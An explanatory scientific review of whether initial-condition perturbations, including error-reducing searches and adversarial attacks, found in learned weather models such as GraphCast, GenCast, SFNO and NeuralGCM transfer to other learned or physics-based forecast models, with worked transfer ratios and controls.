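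### Controls for a fair test

A fair test should compare the transferred perturbation with random ones that have the same size and the same mix of broad and fine patterns. White noise, which is independent at every point, is too easy to beat, because a computed perturbation could outperform it simply by being smooth. When Vonich and Hakim added a small amount of white noise to GraphCast's height field, the resulting differences shrank at first and began to double about once a day only from day three.

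*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes a better way to build random perturbations, developed to test four learned models. The method correlates the random values across neighbouring points and levels, then scales them to the chosen size. For wind, it perturbs a stream function, a field used to calculate both wind components, so that the added wind doesn't pile up air in one place.

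A simpler control would be a perturbation computed for another date, which would have a realistic size and structure but would not match the weather on the date being tested. The dates would not have to be far apart, because the resemblance between Vonich and Hakim's perturbations for height, temperature and wind fell to about a third within 1 to 1.5 days. Adding their average perturbation to every initial condition reduced GraphCast's error by only 1–2%, so most of the benefit of the individual perturbations was specific to their dates.

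Random controls are especially important for untargeted attacks because almost any disturbance to a good analysis makes the forecast somewhat worse. A higher error in the receiving model therefore doesn't by itself show transfer. A lower error is harder to get by accident, so it is stronger evidence that an error-reducing perturbation has transferred.

Measuring the effects of the conversion takes two further runs of the receiving model, one from the unperturbed analysis after interpolation and one from the model's own full-detail analysis. The difference between the two forecasts is the effect of interpolation alone. A third run, in the source model, can test the perturbation with everything the receiving model can't take removed. If that removal alone halves the effect and the transfer ratio is 24%, the conversion accounts for 50 of the 76 percentage points lost, or about two thirds.

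Measuring transfer on a single date can be misleading. After a case study of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, Vonich and Hakim thought GraphCast's perturbations worked about as well in Pangu-Weather, but across 732 start times in 2020 the perturbations worked much less well there. Those forecasts started every 12 hours, so neighbouring cases share much of the same weather and there were fewer than 732 independent tests.

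### One perturbation, two transfer ratios

The choice of score can also change the answer. Ueyama and colleagues tested all 219 extreme rain events in 2022 that met their threshold and GenCast could forecast. They changed only temperature and wind, 12 hours into a GenCast forecast, to reduce the rain in a small box over the following 12 hours. The adversarial method changed the fields directly along gradients, while their own method, guided sampling, steered the forecast as GenCast generated it, which kept the result closer to weather that is likely under the model.

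The table gives their results and the transfer ratios calculated from them. Outside the box, the effect is the typical (root-mean-square) change in forecast rain.

| Perturbation | Rain removed in GenCast | Rain removed in GraphCast | Transfer ratio inside the box | Transfer ratio outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 95% | 48% | 50% | 12% |
| Guided, weakest | 31% | 15% | 48% | 88% |
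| Guided, strongest | 85% | 56% | 66% | 59% |

In GraphCast, the adversarial perturbation kept half its intended effect but only about an eighth of its side effects. It still reduced rain in the target box by nearly half, although a global score would have made it look almost harmless. Tests of attacks should therefore score the effect on the attacker's target as well as on the whole map.

The strongest guided perturbations were smaller than the adversarial ones but removed more rain in GraphCast. The ratios inside the box should be interpreted with care because no perturbation can remove more than 100% of the rain. The effect in GenCast is already near that limit, so a stronger perturbation can raise the ratio by removing more rain in GraphCast but little more in GenCast.

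The experiment also helps clarify the size of Imgrund and colleagues' attack, which is uncertain. Ueyama and colleagues followed the original code and used a limit of 0.07 in normalised units, which matches the larger interpretation of the 0.25% noise limit, about 0.07 standard deviations.

The 50% is hard to interpret for two reasons. The paper describes giving GraphCast the same pair of states as GenCast, 12 hours apart, but GraphCast takes states 6 hours apart, so the input would be unfamiliar. The comparison also lacks a baseline of random perturbations of equal size. Each box was centred on exceptionally heavy rain, so almost any disturbance that shifted the storm would have reduced the rain inside it.

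## GraphCast perturbations run in Pangu-Weather

Between 2024 and 2026, Vonich and Hakim of the University of Washington reported three studies of how GraphCast's error-reducing perturbations perform in Pangu-Weather. These studies are the most complete measurement so far of transfer between learned weather models.

In all three, they searched for the perturbation that minimised GraphCast's loss, a measure of how far its forecast departs from the weather that ERA5 shows for the following days. In simplified form,

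loss = average of w × (forecast − ERA5)²,

where the average covers all forecast times, grid points and variables, and the weight w depends on the area of the grid cell, the level and the variable. Because the search needs the weather that followed, it works only in hindsight.

### The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

During the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, the temperature at Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6 °C, a Canadian record. The heatwave killed more than 1,400 people, according to *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models* (Hakim, Vonich and Snyder, 2025). It was not in GraphCast's training data. In *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, Vonich and Hakim (2024) looked for an initial condition from which GraphCast would have forecast the heatwave ten days ahead.

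GraphCast's day-ten loss over the Pacific Northwest fell by over 90% when the search for a perturbation minimised the error in that region alone. It fell by about 85% when the search minimised the error over the whole globe, since the perturbation also had to improve the forecast elsewhere. Accounts of this study cite either figure as the improvement. The loss is a squared error, so a 90% cut reduces the typical error in degrees or metres by about 68%, and an 85% cut reduces it by about 61%.

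The abstract of the journal version, *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave* (Vonich and Hakim, 2024), reports similar improvements when the GraphCast perturbations are run in Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim inferred that model error played little part in the perturbations, since a change that only offset GraphCast's own errors should not help a network with a different design. Removing the small scales from the perturbation also left a similar improvement, so the benefit didn't depend on fine-scale noise.

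The evidence on Pangu-Weather was more limited than that on GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim showed Pangu-Weather's result as maps, without an error score to compare with GraphCast's. The improved forecast showed the heatwave, but its temperatures two metres above the ground were still about 3–5 °C too low. The evidence also came from a single event, chosen because it was extreme.

In *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025) ran eight learned models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, from the same initial condition. They also ran the models from the starting state of an IFS ensemble member, one of 250, that had forecast the heatwave 12 days ahead. Forecast accuracy varied widely between models. They then ran 1,000-member ensembles in NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid of a physics-based solver and neural networks, and found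 that several starting states led to an accurate long-range forecast.

Miyawaki and colleagues suggest that such starting states may work without being any closer to the true atmosphere, because their errors cancel the model's. However, their conference abstract gives no scores, and differences in accuracy between models do not show how much each one improved, since a model that forecast the heatwave badly from the new initial condition may have done even worse from ERA5. Still, the result makes it hard to generalise from Pangu-Weather's success in this case.

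### 732 start times in 2020

Vonich and Hakim (2025) repeated the search for two start times on every day of 2020 to find out whether the heatwave was typical. They describe this work in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, a preprint they revised in June 2026. The published version is *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, which the American Meteorological Society's *Little ice age, wave-dampening hurricanes* lists among its peer-reviewed papers.

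The searches minimised GraphCast's global loss over 14 days. At ten days the loss was 86% lower on average than in the control forecasts, with reductions of 77% to 91% across all 732 forecasts. For about 60 of the start times, a longer search with more precise arithmetic kept GraphCast's forecasts skilful for about four weeks.

The perturbations improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts much less than GraphCast's. Pangu-Weather's average improvement peaked on day four, when its error was 21% below the control's, compared with 62% for GraphCast, a transfer ratio of 34%. The two percentages may not cover the same variables, because Vonich and Hakim discuss Pangu-Weather's result in terms of Z500 and GraphCast's in terms of its loss, which includes all its variables.

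Results varied a lot by date. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts were worse than their controls, while the best had 60% less error at ten days. The heatwave may simply have been a date when the perturbation transferred well.

Vonich and Hakim interpret the day-four figures as a rough 2:1 ratio of model error to initial-condition error. They reason that the 21% that carried over to Pangu-Weather corrected the analysis, and the remaining 41 percentage points offset errors peculiar to GraphCast. But they also give four reasons why Pangu-Weather gained less. It has its own biases, which the perturbation wasn't computed to offset, and the conversion drops the earlier input time, drops vertical velocity and precipitation, and adds interpolation errors.

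Conversion losses would reduce the gain even if all the error came from ERA5, so the 2:1 ratio probably overstates the share of GraphCast's own error. The ratio could also understate that share, because GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both learned from ERA5 and may have some errors in common. A perturbation that offset a shared error would help both models without bringing the analysis closer to the truth.

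Numerical precision may explain why the improvement in Pangu-Weather peaked so early. Vonich and Hakim stopped most searches at 14 days because longer ones needed adjustments too fine for 32-bit numbers. If the later days of the forecast depend on such fine adjustments, the conversion, which drops an input time and interpolates the rest, would remove much of the effect on those days. The effect on the first few days depends more on broad features, which the conversion preserves better.

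The June 2026 revision adds a check with MERRA-2, NASA's reconstruction of past weather. For twelve dates, Vonich and Hakim started GraphCast from MERRA-2 and scored it against MERRA-2, and the loss again fell substantially. The method therefore doesn't depend on a peculiarity of ERA5. The search can also bring GraphCast close to whichever reconstruction is the target, even though the two differ. If the perturbations mostly correct analysis error, they should bring the ERA5 and MERRA-2 states for the same moment closer together, which would be useful to test.

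The interpretation had shifted by July 2025. In their slides, Hakim and colleagues described Pangu-Weather's gains as much smaller than GraphCast's, took this as a sign that model error mattered, and proposed adjusting the model and the initial condition together.

### Are the perturbations adversarial?

Vonich and Hakim say their search may amount to an adversarial attack, in which the perturbation changes GraphCast's forecast by exploiting quirks of the network rather than by making physically meaningful changes to the weather. They note that adversarial perturbations can transfer between models, so success in Pangu-Weather would not rule this out. They still think their method is less prone to the problem, for three reasons.

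The search for GraphCast perturbations minimises a loss, which distinguishes it from untargeted attacks but not from targeted ones. A targeted attack minimises the distance between the forecast and the false forecast that the attacker wants. Computationally, the GraphCast search differs only in its target, which is the real weather of the following two weeks. Whether it exploits quirks of the network depends on what it has to change to reach that target.

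They also found that the loss stopped falling at a certain level, even with ten times as many steps. If GraphCast could be made to produce any forecast, the error might be expected to keep falling towards zero. The floor shows only that the search has reached the limit of what a change to the initial condition can do in GraphCast, not how that change works.

The most interesting evidence is a search for 1–14 January 2020 that started from a randomly chosen weather state instead of ERA5 and still came close to the state the normal search had found. Vonich and Hakim argue that reproducing 56 successive states, four a day for 14 days, requires a very precise initial condition, which leaves little room for arbitrary changes.

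This is good evidence that two weeks of weather determine GraphCast's best starting state fairly closely, but not that this state is the true one. Two random states for the same time of year can differ by more than 100 m in Z500, whereas a typical perturbation changes it by about 5 m. A search can therefore recover the weather pattern without showing whether the last 5 m correct an error in ERA5 or offset a bias in GraphCast. Even if every search ended at exactly the same state, that would only show that the state is best for GraphCast.

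The average perturbation does look physical, because other evidence also suggests that ERA5's Hadley circulation is too weak. But the average is a small part of each perturbation, as the typical sizes show:

| Variable | Average perturbation over all dates | Typical perturbation on one date |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 0.04 °C | 0.33 °C |
| Z500 | 0.63 m | 5.0 m |
| West–east wind at 200 hPa | 0.04 m/s | 0.39 m/s |
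| Specific humidity at 700 hPa | 0.02 g/kg | 0.08 g/kg |

For temperature, height and wind, the average perturbation is roughly an eighth to a tenth of the typical perturbation's size. It has a recognisable physical pattern, but its benefit on its own is only 1–2%, so it can't account for an 86% gain. The perturbations are about as large as typical analysis errors, which makes them plausible corrections. However, size alone can't establish that they correct real errors, because Imgrund and colleagues' attack on GenCast was also well within the expected errors.

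The arguments show that the search is stable and well constrained, but they don't distinguish corrections to the analysis from compensation for GraphCast's errors. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the perturbations contain both, and in their next study they tried to separate the two.

### Correcting the model instead of the initial condition

Forecasters had the same difficulty with physics-based models. In the 1990s they used adjoint models to compute the initial changes that would most reduce the error of a two-day forecast, which they called "key analysis errors". In their November 2026 preprint, Vonich and Hakim describe a 2005 study by Isaksen and colleagues, who found that different ways of measuring the forecast error produced very different perturbations with similar benefits. The perturbations also often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse, which a true correction to the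 analysis shouldn't do.

Vonich and Hakim approached the question by leaving ERA5 alone and correcting GraphCast. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique for adjusting a large neural network with relatively few new numbers. A network layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + cBA.

W is an m × n matrix, B is m × r, A is r × n, and c is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is small. For a 512 × 512 matrix, changing every weight would mean choosing 262,144 numbers, but a rank-2 correction needs only 2 × (512 + 512) = 2,048. B starts at zero, so the search begins with the original GraphCast.

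They applied such corrections to 64 matrices in the part of GraphCast that passes information around its mesh, and computed them separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. With r = 1, the corrections had 90,112 adjustable numbers per date. Tuning these reduced GraphCast's ten-day error by 86%, about as much as changing all 10.8 million values of the initial condition did.

A much better forecast is weak evidence that ERA5 was wrong, because LoRA corrections to GraphCast improved the forecast as much with ERA5 unchanged. That improvement is equally weak evidence that the corrections match GraphCast's true errors, because each one was fitted to a single forecast whose outcome was already known.

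More flexible corrections fit the known outcome even better. The loss, averaged over ten days, fell by 79% when only the initial condition could change, 76% with a single LoRA correction, and 87% with a new LoRA correction for each forecast day. Vonich and Hakim say they can't tell where physically meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. They now question their earlier reading of the 30-day forecasts as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for that long.

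### Shifting the correction between model and initial condition

The next experiment allowed both to change at once and varied how much each could do. To the loss, Vonich and Hakim added one penalty on the size of the change to the initial condition and another on the size of the LoRA correction, with weights

λ_IC = 0.3 e^(−ρ/2) and λ_W = 0.3 e^(ρ/2).

They scaled the penalties to weigh the two kinds of change about equally at ρ = 0. At ρ = −20 the penalty for changing the initial condition is so large that nearly all the correction goes into the model, and at ρ = 20 nearly all of it goes into the initial condition. They ran the search at 11 values of ρ for each of the 36 dates.

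GraphCast's total gain hardly depended on the division. With both corrections in place, its root-mean-square error in Z500, averaged over days one to ten, fell by 74% at ρ = −20, by about 80% near the middle and by 77% at ρ = 20. Pangu-Weather could receive only the initial condition, so its gain shows how much of that part transferred:

| | GraphCast, initial condition only | Pangu-Weather, same initial condition | Transfer ratio |
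|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −20 | About 0% | About 0% | – |
| ρ = 0 | 29% | 8% | 28% |
| ρ = 20 | 75% | 13% | 17% |

From ρ = 0 to ρ = 20, the improvement from the initial condition grew by 46 percentage points in GraphCast but only five in Pangu-Weather. About 11% of this extra improvement transferred, compared with 28% of the improvement at ρ = 0. As the search put more of the correction into the initial condition, a larger share of it was specific to GraphCast.

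Vonich and Hakim had expected Pangu-Weather to do best at some intermediate value of ρ, where LoRA would absorb GraphCast's errors and leave a cleaner correction in the initial condition. That happened on day one and, more weakly, on day two. From day three onwards, Pangu-Weather did best with the full change to the initial condition. Most of the extra change barely improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, but on average it did not make them worse over the ten days.

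At ρ = −4, the initial-condition and LoRA corrections together reduced the error by 79%, while their separate gains summed to 41%. Each correction was adapted to the other, so neither can be taken to measure a single source of error.

### A gate that requires both models to improve

Penalties on size couldn't separate the two sources, so Vonich and Hakim used Pangu-Weather's forecasts to choose which changes to the initial condition to keep. They call this gated optimisation. The proposed changes still came from GraphCast, because Pangu-Weather's official software makes forecasts but doesn't compute gradients.

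At each iteration, the procedure works as follows:

1. GraphCast's gradients suggest a small change to the initial condition and a small change to the LoRA correction.
2. Pangu-Weather runs for ten days from the proposed initial condition, after conversion to its grid and variables.
3. The program adds up Pangu-Weather's root-mean-square errors in Z500 for the ten days and compares the total with the lowest so far.
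4. If both models improve, the change to the initial condition stays.
5. If only GraphCast improves, the program rejects that change and updates LoRA instead.
6. If GraphCast doesn't improve, neither change stays, even if Pangu-Weather does better.

Each search ran 200 iterations with a five-day GraphCast forecast and 200 more with a ten-day one. In the first round, 17% of the proposals changed the initial condition, 45% changed LoRA and 38% changed nothing. In the second round, the shares were 10%, 22% and 68%. For each date, about 54 of the 400 proposals led to accepted changes to the initial condition. Late in each round, further proposals in most searches had little or no effect in Pangu-Weather.

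A comparison search ran without the gate and kept every change to the initial condition that improved GraphCast's forecast. The table gives the average reduction in Z500 root-mean-square error over days one to ten.

| | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial condition without the gate | 79% | 14% | 18% |
| Initial condition with the gate | 31% | 21% | 68% |
| Gated initial condition plus LoRA | 75% | Does not receive LoRA | – |

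The gate raised the transfer ratio almost fourfold, but mostly by removing improvements that appeared only in GraphCast. The fall in GraphCast's gain from 79% to 31% would have raised the ratio to 45% even if Pangu-Weather's gain had stayed at 14%. Pangu-Weather's gain also rose by seven percentage points. On several dates the gated initial condition helped Pangu-Weather more than GraphCast, which never happened without the gate.

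The LoRA correction recovered most of what GraphCast had lost, as would be expected if the gate had moved the compensation for GraphCast's errors from the initial condition into the model. However, the correction was of little use without its matching initial condition. Applied to the original ERA5 state, it improved GraphCast's forecasts by 7% on day one but made them 9% worse on day five. A correction for a general fault in GraphCast should have helped from either initial condition.

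Part of the gate's benefit for Pangu-Weather may come from stopping in time, since an ungated search can eventually worsen Pangu-Weather's forecast while still improving GraphCast's. When Vonich and Hakim compared Pangu-Weather's best result from each search, the ungated version did better on half of the dates. The gate more consistently brought the two models into agreement, doing so on all 36 dates.

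The gate kept changes because they lowered Pangu-Weather's error on that date, and the 21% is the reduction in the same error on the same date. Some of that reduction may therefore come from fitting to Pangu-Weather, just as part of the 79% comes from fitting to GraphCast. Running the gated initial conditions in a third model would show how much of the gain is general. Vonich and Hakim likewise say that agreement between two models can't prove that an analysis is better, and they call for tests against independent observations and more models.

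A smaller complication is that the choice of year may lead the experiment to understate transfer slightly. Pangu-Weather's training data run to 2017 and include all 36 dates, while GraphCast's end in 2015. This may be one reason Pangu-Weather's control forecasts had 14 m less root-mean-square error than GraphCast's, which left them less room to improve. The 2020 study doesn't have this problem because neither model trained on that year.

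### Two different figures of 21%

The 21% for 2020 and the 21% for the gated search measure different things. The first is the reduction in mean squared error on day four, the best day, without the gate. The second is the reduction in root-mean-square error over all ten days.

The 2020 result can be compared with the later one by converting mean squared error to root-mean-square error. A mean squared error of 79% of the control's corresponds to a root-mean-square error of √0.79, or 89%, so the 2020 reduction was only about 11% on the later measure. The same conversion lowers GraphCast's reduction from 62% to 38% and the transfer ratio from 34% to 29%. The natural counterpart to the 2020 result is the later study's ungated 14%, which is somewhat higher than 11%, perhaps because that study used a shorter search, a penalty on rough perturbations and different dates.

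### What a reversed perturbation would do

All of these perturbations were computed to help. An attacker wants to do harm, and for small perturbations there is a simple link between the two. Let e be the control forecast's error in the receiving model, and suppose that the response is linear, so that a perturbation δ changes the forecast by Lδ and the reversed perturbation −δ changes it by −Lδ. The squared errors are then

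|e + Lδ|² = |e|² + 2e · Lδ + |Lδ|²

|e − Lδ|² = |e|² − 2e · Lδ + |Lδ|².

If the original perturbation lowers the squared error by G, the reversed one raises it by

G + 2|Lδ|².

The second term can't be negative, so the reversed perturbation raises the squared error by at least as much as the original lowered it. For example, if a forecast of Z500 is 50 m too high and a perturbation lowers it by 10 m, the squared error falls by 900 m², from 2,500 to 1,600 m². The reversed perturbation makes the forecast 60 m too high, which raises the squared error by 1,100 m², to 3,600 m².

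The same reasoning applies to the average over many dates, including those on which the original perturbation worsened Pangu-Weather's forecast. For the 2020 study, it implies that reversing GraphCast's perturbations would raise Pangu-Weather's mean squared error on day four by at least 21% on average. The reversed perturbations would be the same size as the originals, which are about as large as ordinary analysis errors.

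This is an inference from the error-reducing results, and Vonich and Hakim did not set out to test it. A test would take little compute, and a comparison with random perturbations of the same size and texture would show how much of the rise was due to direction.

The argument becomes unreliable as the forecast gets longer. Vonich and Hakim put the limit of linear calculations for the atmosphere at about five days, so day four is close to that limit. By day ten, the argument fails. To cut GraphCast's squared error by 86%, the perturbation has to change the forecast by at least 63% of the original error. If the response were linear, reversing the perturbation would raise the squared error by at least 164%. Ten-day forecasts are already so inaccurate that they would probably become no better than the weather of a random day before their errors grew that much.

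An attacker also couldn't compute these perturbations in time to use them, because they depend on the weather of the following two weeks. In a live attack, the search would have to push the forecast away from the control forecast or towards an invented outcome. Either approach would give a different perturbation with its own transfer ratio.

The argument applies even less to targeted attacks. Reversing an error-reducing perturbation amplifies the forecast's existing errors, and the attacker can't choose the place or the kind of weather. A 21% rise in global error could consist of many small displacements of highs and lows, with no false storm anywhere.

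In *Constructing extreme heatwave storylines with differentiable climate models*, Whittaker and Di Luca (2026) ran a targeted search for how bad the 2021 heatwave could have been, adjusting NeuralGCM's initial conditions to make it hotter. The result was up to 3.7 °C hotter than the most extreme member of a 75-member ensemble. Reversing that perturbation would tend to make the heatwave milder, but the arithmetic above can't predict what either version would do in GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. That depends on whether the same changes warm this particular region in each model, which a global error score doesn't measure.

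## Whether sensitivities found in learned models hold in physics-based models

No published study appears to have taken a perturbation found with a learned model and run it in the IFS or any other fully physics-based forecast model. Vonich and Hakim call for such a test, as do Whittaker and Di Luca, who suggest using the Canadian weather service's model for their heatwave perturbations.

Meteorologists have long done similar experiments, starting one physics-based model from another's analysis. In these transplant experiments, which Vonich and Hakim summarise, forecast errors that vary from case to case mostly carry over to the new model with the analysis, while persistent biases do not. An ordinary difference between two analyses therefore tends to keep its effect when the model changes. A difference computed from a network's gradients may not, because the search selects for the largest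 change in that network's forecast, whether or not the atmosphere would respond the same way.

Without a direct test, the best evidence comes from comparing the gradients of learned and physics-based models. If the gradients point in similar directions, a small perturbation that changes one model's forecast should also change the other's.

### Cyclone Xynthia in SFNO and COAMPS

In 2014, Doyle and colleagues used the adjoint of COAMPS, the US Navy's regional physics-based model, to find which features of the initial condition most influenced the winds of Cyclone Xynthia, which struck western France in February 2010 and killed more than 50 people. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, including Doyle, repeated the calculation with SFNO, the version of FourCastNet built for a sphere, in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025).

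The forecast quantity J was the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay, 36 hours after the start:

J = (1/N) Σ ½ (u² + v²),

where u and v are the west–east and south–north winds and N is the number of grid points. For SFNO, the chain rule runs back through six 6-hour steps.

| | COAMPS adjoint | SFNO gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A filament of moist air about 40 km wide, running from west of the Azores towards Portugal | The same filament, with less fine detail |
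| Height | Strongest between 1000 and 500 hPa | Strongest from the surface to 450 hPa, with a further signal high in the atmosphere |
| Tilt | Against the slope of the warm front | Much the same |
| South–north wind | An S-shaped pattern west of Portugal | The same shape, with weaker peaks |
| Geopotential (height of pressure surfaces) | Not one of the model's variables | Stronger than for any other variable |

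In both models, moistening the filament and drying the air on either side of it strengthens the storm. The later review *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) concludes that both methods identify the filament as the main driver of the storm. For SFNO, this is true only if geopotential is left out.

The high-altitude signal is the clearest sign of a fault in SFNO. Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason why it should affect low-level winds a day and a half later, and suggest the model may have learned a spurious correlation.

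Sensitivity maps that look alike can still have only a moderate cosine. Suppose one model is equally sensitive across a strip 40 km wide, and the other across a strip 160 km wide with the same centre. Both maps highlight the same feature, but the cosine between the two gradients is √(40/160), or 0.5. If the gradients had equal length, half of a small perturbation's effect would transfer. The dry flanks in COAMPS would lower the cosine further, because a perturbation based on the wide strip would add moisture where COAMPS is sensitive in the opposite direction.

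Baño-Medina and colleagues report no cosine similarity for the Xynthia comparison, which they call purely qualitative because the two calculations differ in several ways. SFNO started from ERA5 and uses relative humidity, while COAMPS started from an American analysis and uses specific humidity. Their grids and levels also differ. Chen and colleagues measured cosine similarity against an adjoint for 11 events, but in simulated convection. Their values ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8, which shows how much the result can depend on the network.

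### What the Xynthia perturbations did

Baño-Medina and colleagues also turned SFNO's gradient into a perturbation and ran it in SFNO. They used

δ = 0.4 × (F − X)² × g,

where X is the initial value of each variable, F its forecast value 36 hours later, and g the sensitivity. They chose the factor 0.4 to keep the perturbation close to typical analysis errors, with maximum values of about 1 °C and 1 m/s. The squared term puts most of the perturbation where the weather changes most, which may also suppress spurious parts of the gradient in quiet regions.

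The positive version of these perturbations, which were not computed to reduce a forecast's error, strengthened the storm, and the negative version weakened it. Each changed the kinetic energy by up to 70 m²/s². Where the control forecast has a wind of 20 m/s (a kinetic energy of 200 m²/s²), an increase of 70 m²/s² raises the wind to about 23 m/s. The two responses were nearly symmetric, which suggests that the forecast was still changing roughly in proportion to the perturbation.

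Moving the same perturbation 20° west, or 20° west and 25° north, had little or no effect. This is a better control than random noise, because only the perturbation's position relative to the storm changes. The result shows that SFNO responds to the storm's surroundings rather than to any disturbance of that shape.

When COAMPS was given its own perturbation, the wind changes were similar in size and pattern to those in SFNO, but surface pressure changed less in SFNO. In the real atmosphere, a stronger large-scale wind normally comes with a steeper pressure gradient, so SFNO may not link wind and pressure correctly.

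The study shows that SFNO and COAMPS have similar sensitivities and respond similarly to separate perturbations. Two more forecasts would have tested transfer, one with SFNO's perturbation in COAMPS and one with COAMPS's perturbation in SFNO. Without them, the study gives no transfer ratio in either direction.

The SFNO experiment also provides little evidence about stronger attacks. Its perturbation follows a single gradient, taken at the control forecast, and adds a few metres per second to the wind. Imgrund and colleagues' attack on GenCast, which took many steps, added 30.7 m/s on average. The two experiments used different models and targets, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a long search moves away from the state where the first gradient was taken and can find responses that this gradient doesn't indicate. Two models that agree well at the first step could therefore diverge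 after many steps.

### Heights, vertical noise and grid marks

Baño-Medina and colleagues found that SFNO depended on geopotential for two typhoons, Lupit and Nuri, as it did for Xynthia. The sensitivity pattern looks plausible. It is a train of waves that lies further west in longer forecasts, as expected when the wind carries disturbances eastwards. But a perturbation that relies on geopotential may lose much of its effect in a physics-based model that doesn't take geopotential as an input.

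Many such models calculate the height of a pressure surface from surface pressure, temperature and humidity. Warm air takes up more room, so the thickness of the layer between two pressure surfaces depends on its average temperature T (in kelvin):

thickness = (R/g₀) × T × ln(p₁/p₂),

where R is the gas constant for air, g₀ is gravity, and p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the bottom and top. Between 1000 and 500 hPa, each degree of warming adds about 20 m. Suppose that a perturbation raises Z500 by 5 m, leaves the 1000 hPa surface alone, and warms the layer by only 0.1 °C. The network receives all 5 m. A physics-based model that starts from temperature and surface pressure receives 2 m, so 60% of the height change has gone before the forecast begins.

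*Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* cites a 2024 study by Tian, Holdaway and Kleist that found more general unphysical behavior in both GraphCast and NeuralGCM, most visible in vertical cross-sections. The study examined each model's tangent linear model, which carries a small perturbation forward in time, and its adjoint, which carries sensitivities backward.

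That finding is less favourable than the Xynthia result, where the vertical patterns mostly agreed. The studies used different networks, and even SFNO showed an unexplained signal at high altitude. A comparison at only one level, such as 500 hPa, could easily miss this kind of fault.

GraphCast's error-reducing perturbations also partly reflect the network's design. Vonich and Hakim mapped how much the perturbations varied from date to date and found slightly less variation along the edges and corners of GraphCast's mesh. They attribute this pattern to the layers that move data between the latitude–longitude grid and the mesh. Neither the atmosphere nor a physics-based model has this mesh, so this part of a perturbation should have no special effect in either. The pattern is faint, though, and the perturbations' broader patterns look much more physical.

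### How ordinary ensemble perturbations evolve

Evidence from data assimilation is more encouraging. Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, used GraphCast to carry an ensemble forward inside an assimilation system whose main model was MPAS, a physics-based model. They compared this system with one that also used MPAS for the ensemble. Over a month of real observations, the two ensembles had similar spread and similar covariances, which describe how errors in different places and variables are related. The GraphCast system performed as well as the MPAS-only system or better, except near the top of the model.

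If P is the covariance of the initial errors and L is the model's linear response to a small perturbation, the covariance after one forecast step is

P′ = L P Lᵀ.

Similar values of P′ show that the two models respond alike to typical errors on average, but they are much weaker evidence about the response to one carefully chosen perturbation. Such a perturbation may lie in a direction that P rarely includes, and then even a very large response in GraphCast would hardly affect the ensemble's spread. An attacker has good reason to look for such directions. This result therefore makes it more plausible that an ordinary-looking perturbation would transfer, but doesn't show whether one that exploits a peculiarity of GraphCast would.

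### NeuralGCM, part physics and part network

NeuralGCM is part physics-based and part learned. A conventional solver uses the equations of motion to calculate how the air moves, and a neural network trained on ERA5 supplies the effects of clouds, radiation and other processes that the solver can't represent. The solver is differentiable, like the network, so researchers can compute perturbations using gradients through both parts.

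In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a search to turn ordinary hurricanes into storms like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. Their method is a targeted attack, though they wanted plausible examples of extreme events for research and planning.

The main case was Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north to Nova Scotia in 2022. A 1,000-step search on NeuralGCM's coarsest version, which has a 2.8° grid, looked for perturbations that would lower the pressure at a point off the mid-Atlantic coast two days later. The search penalised large perturbations and those that made pressure surfaces move quickly in the first hour, since the latter tend to be noise that soon disappears. The forecast storm turned west and reached 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the control forecast and 940 hPa observed in Hurricane Sandy. With a size penalty five times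 as strong, it still reached about 940 hPa.

They then ran the same initial condition, interpolated to finer grids, in NeuralGCM's 1.4° and 0.7° versions. The storm reached 927 and 929 hPa, within one coarse grid cell of its original position. Each version has a separately trained network, so this is a transfer test, and one of the few for a perturbation designed to create a false event.

The transfer ratio is uncertain because the paper gives no control forecasts for the finer versions. If the control storms in those versions also reached 976 hPa, 86% of the pressure drop transferred to the 1.4° version and 82% to the 0.7° version. If the 0.7° control storm instead reached, say, 960 hPa, the ratio for that version would be only 54%. A coarse grid cell is up to 300 km wide, so a shift of one cell could put landfall in a different state.

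The versions share a solver, a general design and their training data, so transfer between them is weaker evidence about the IFS than transfer between unrelated models would be. The way the storm forms is better evidence. Most of the effect came from changing the surrounding flow, in particular a trough in the jet stream that merged with the hurricane. Changing only the surroundings produced a storm of 954 hPa, while changing only the hurricane left the forecast close to the control, apart from delaying the storm's northward movement. The equations of motion govern how a trough and a cyclone interact at this scale, and the IFS also solves those equations.

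Two features of the experiment also give reason for doubt. The 2.8° grid is far too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core, and the control forecast made Fiona about 40 to 55 hPa too weak. A model with a realistic hurricane might respond differently to the same trough. Hakim and Agrawal consider this a major weakness and call for tests in a high-resolution traditional model. The trough was also near the limit of what observers have recorded. Its air reached −22 °C at 500 hPa, 1 °C colder than the record low at Wallops Island, Virginia, for that date and hour.

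None of 1,000 random temperature perturbations of similar average size produced anything like the false storm. Hakim and Agrawal found similar storms from four other hurricanes, all deeper than Sandy, so the result did not depend on choosing Fiona.

NeuralGCM's false storms also look more realistic than those that Froelich and Engelke obtained from GraphCast, where the temperature and wind contrasts were too weak. In NeuralGCM, the contrasts sharpened on the finer grids, and a warm front wrapped around the storm as one did in the real Sandy. The solver probably explains some of this difference, because it limits how far a forecast can stray from the equations of motion.

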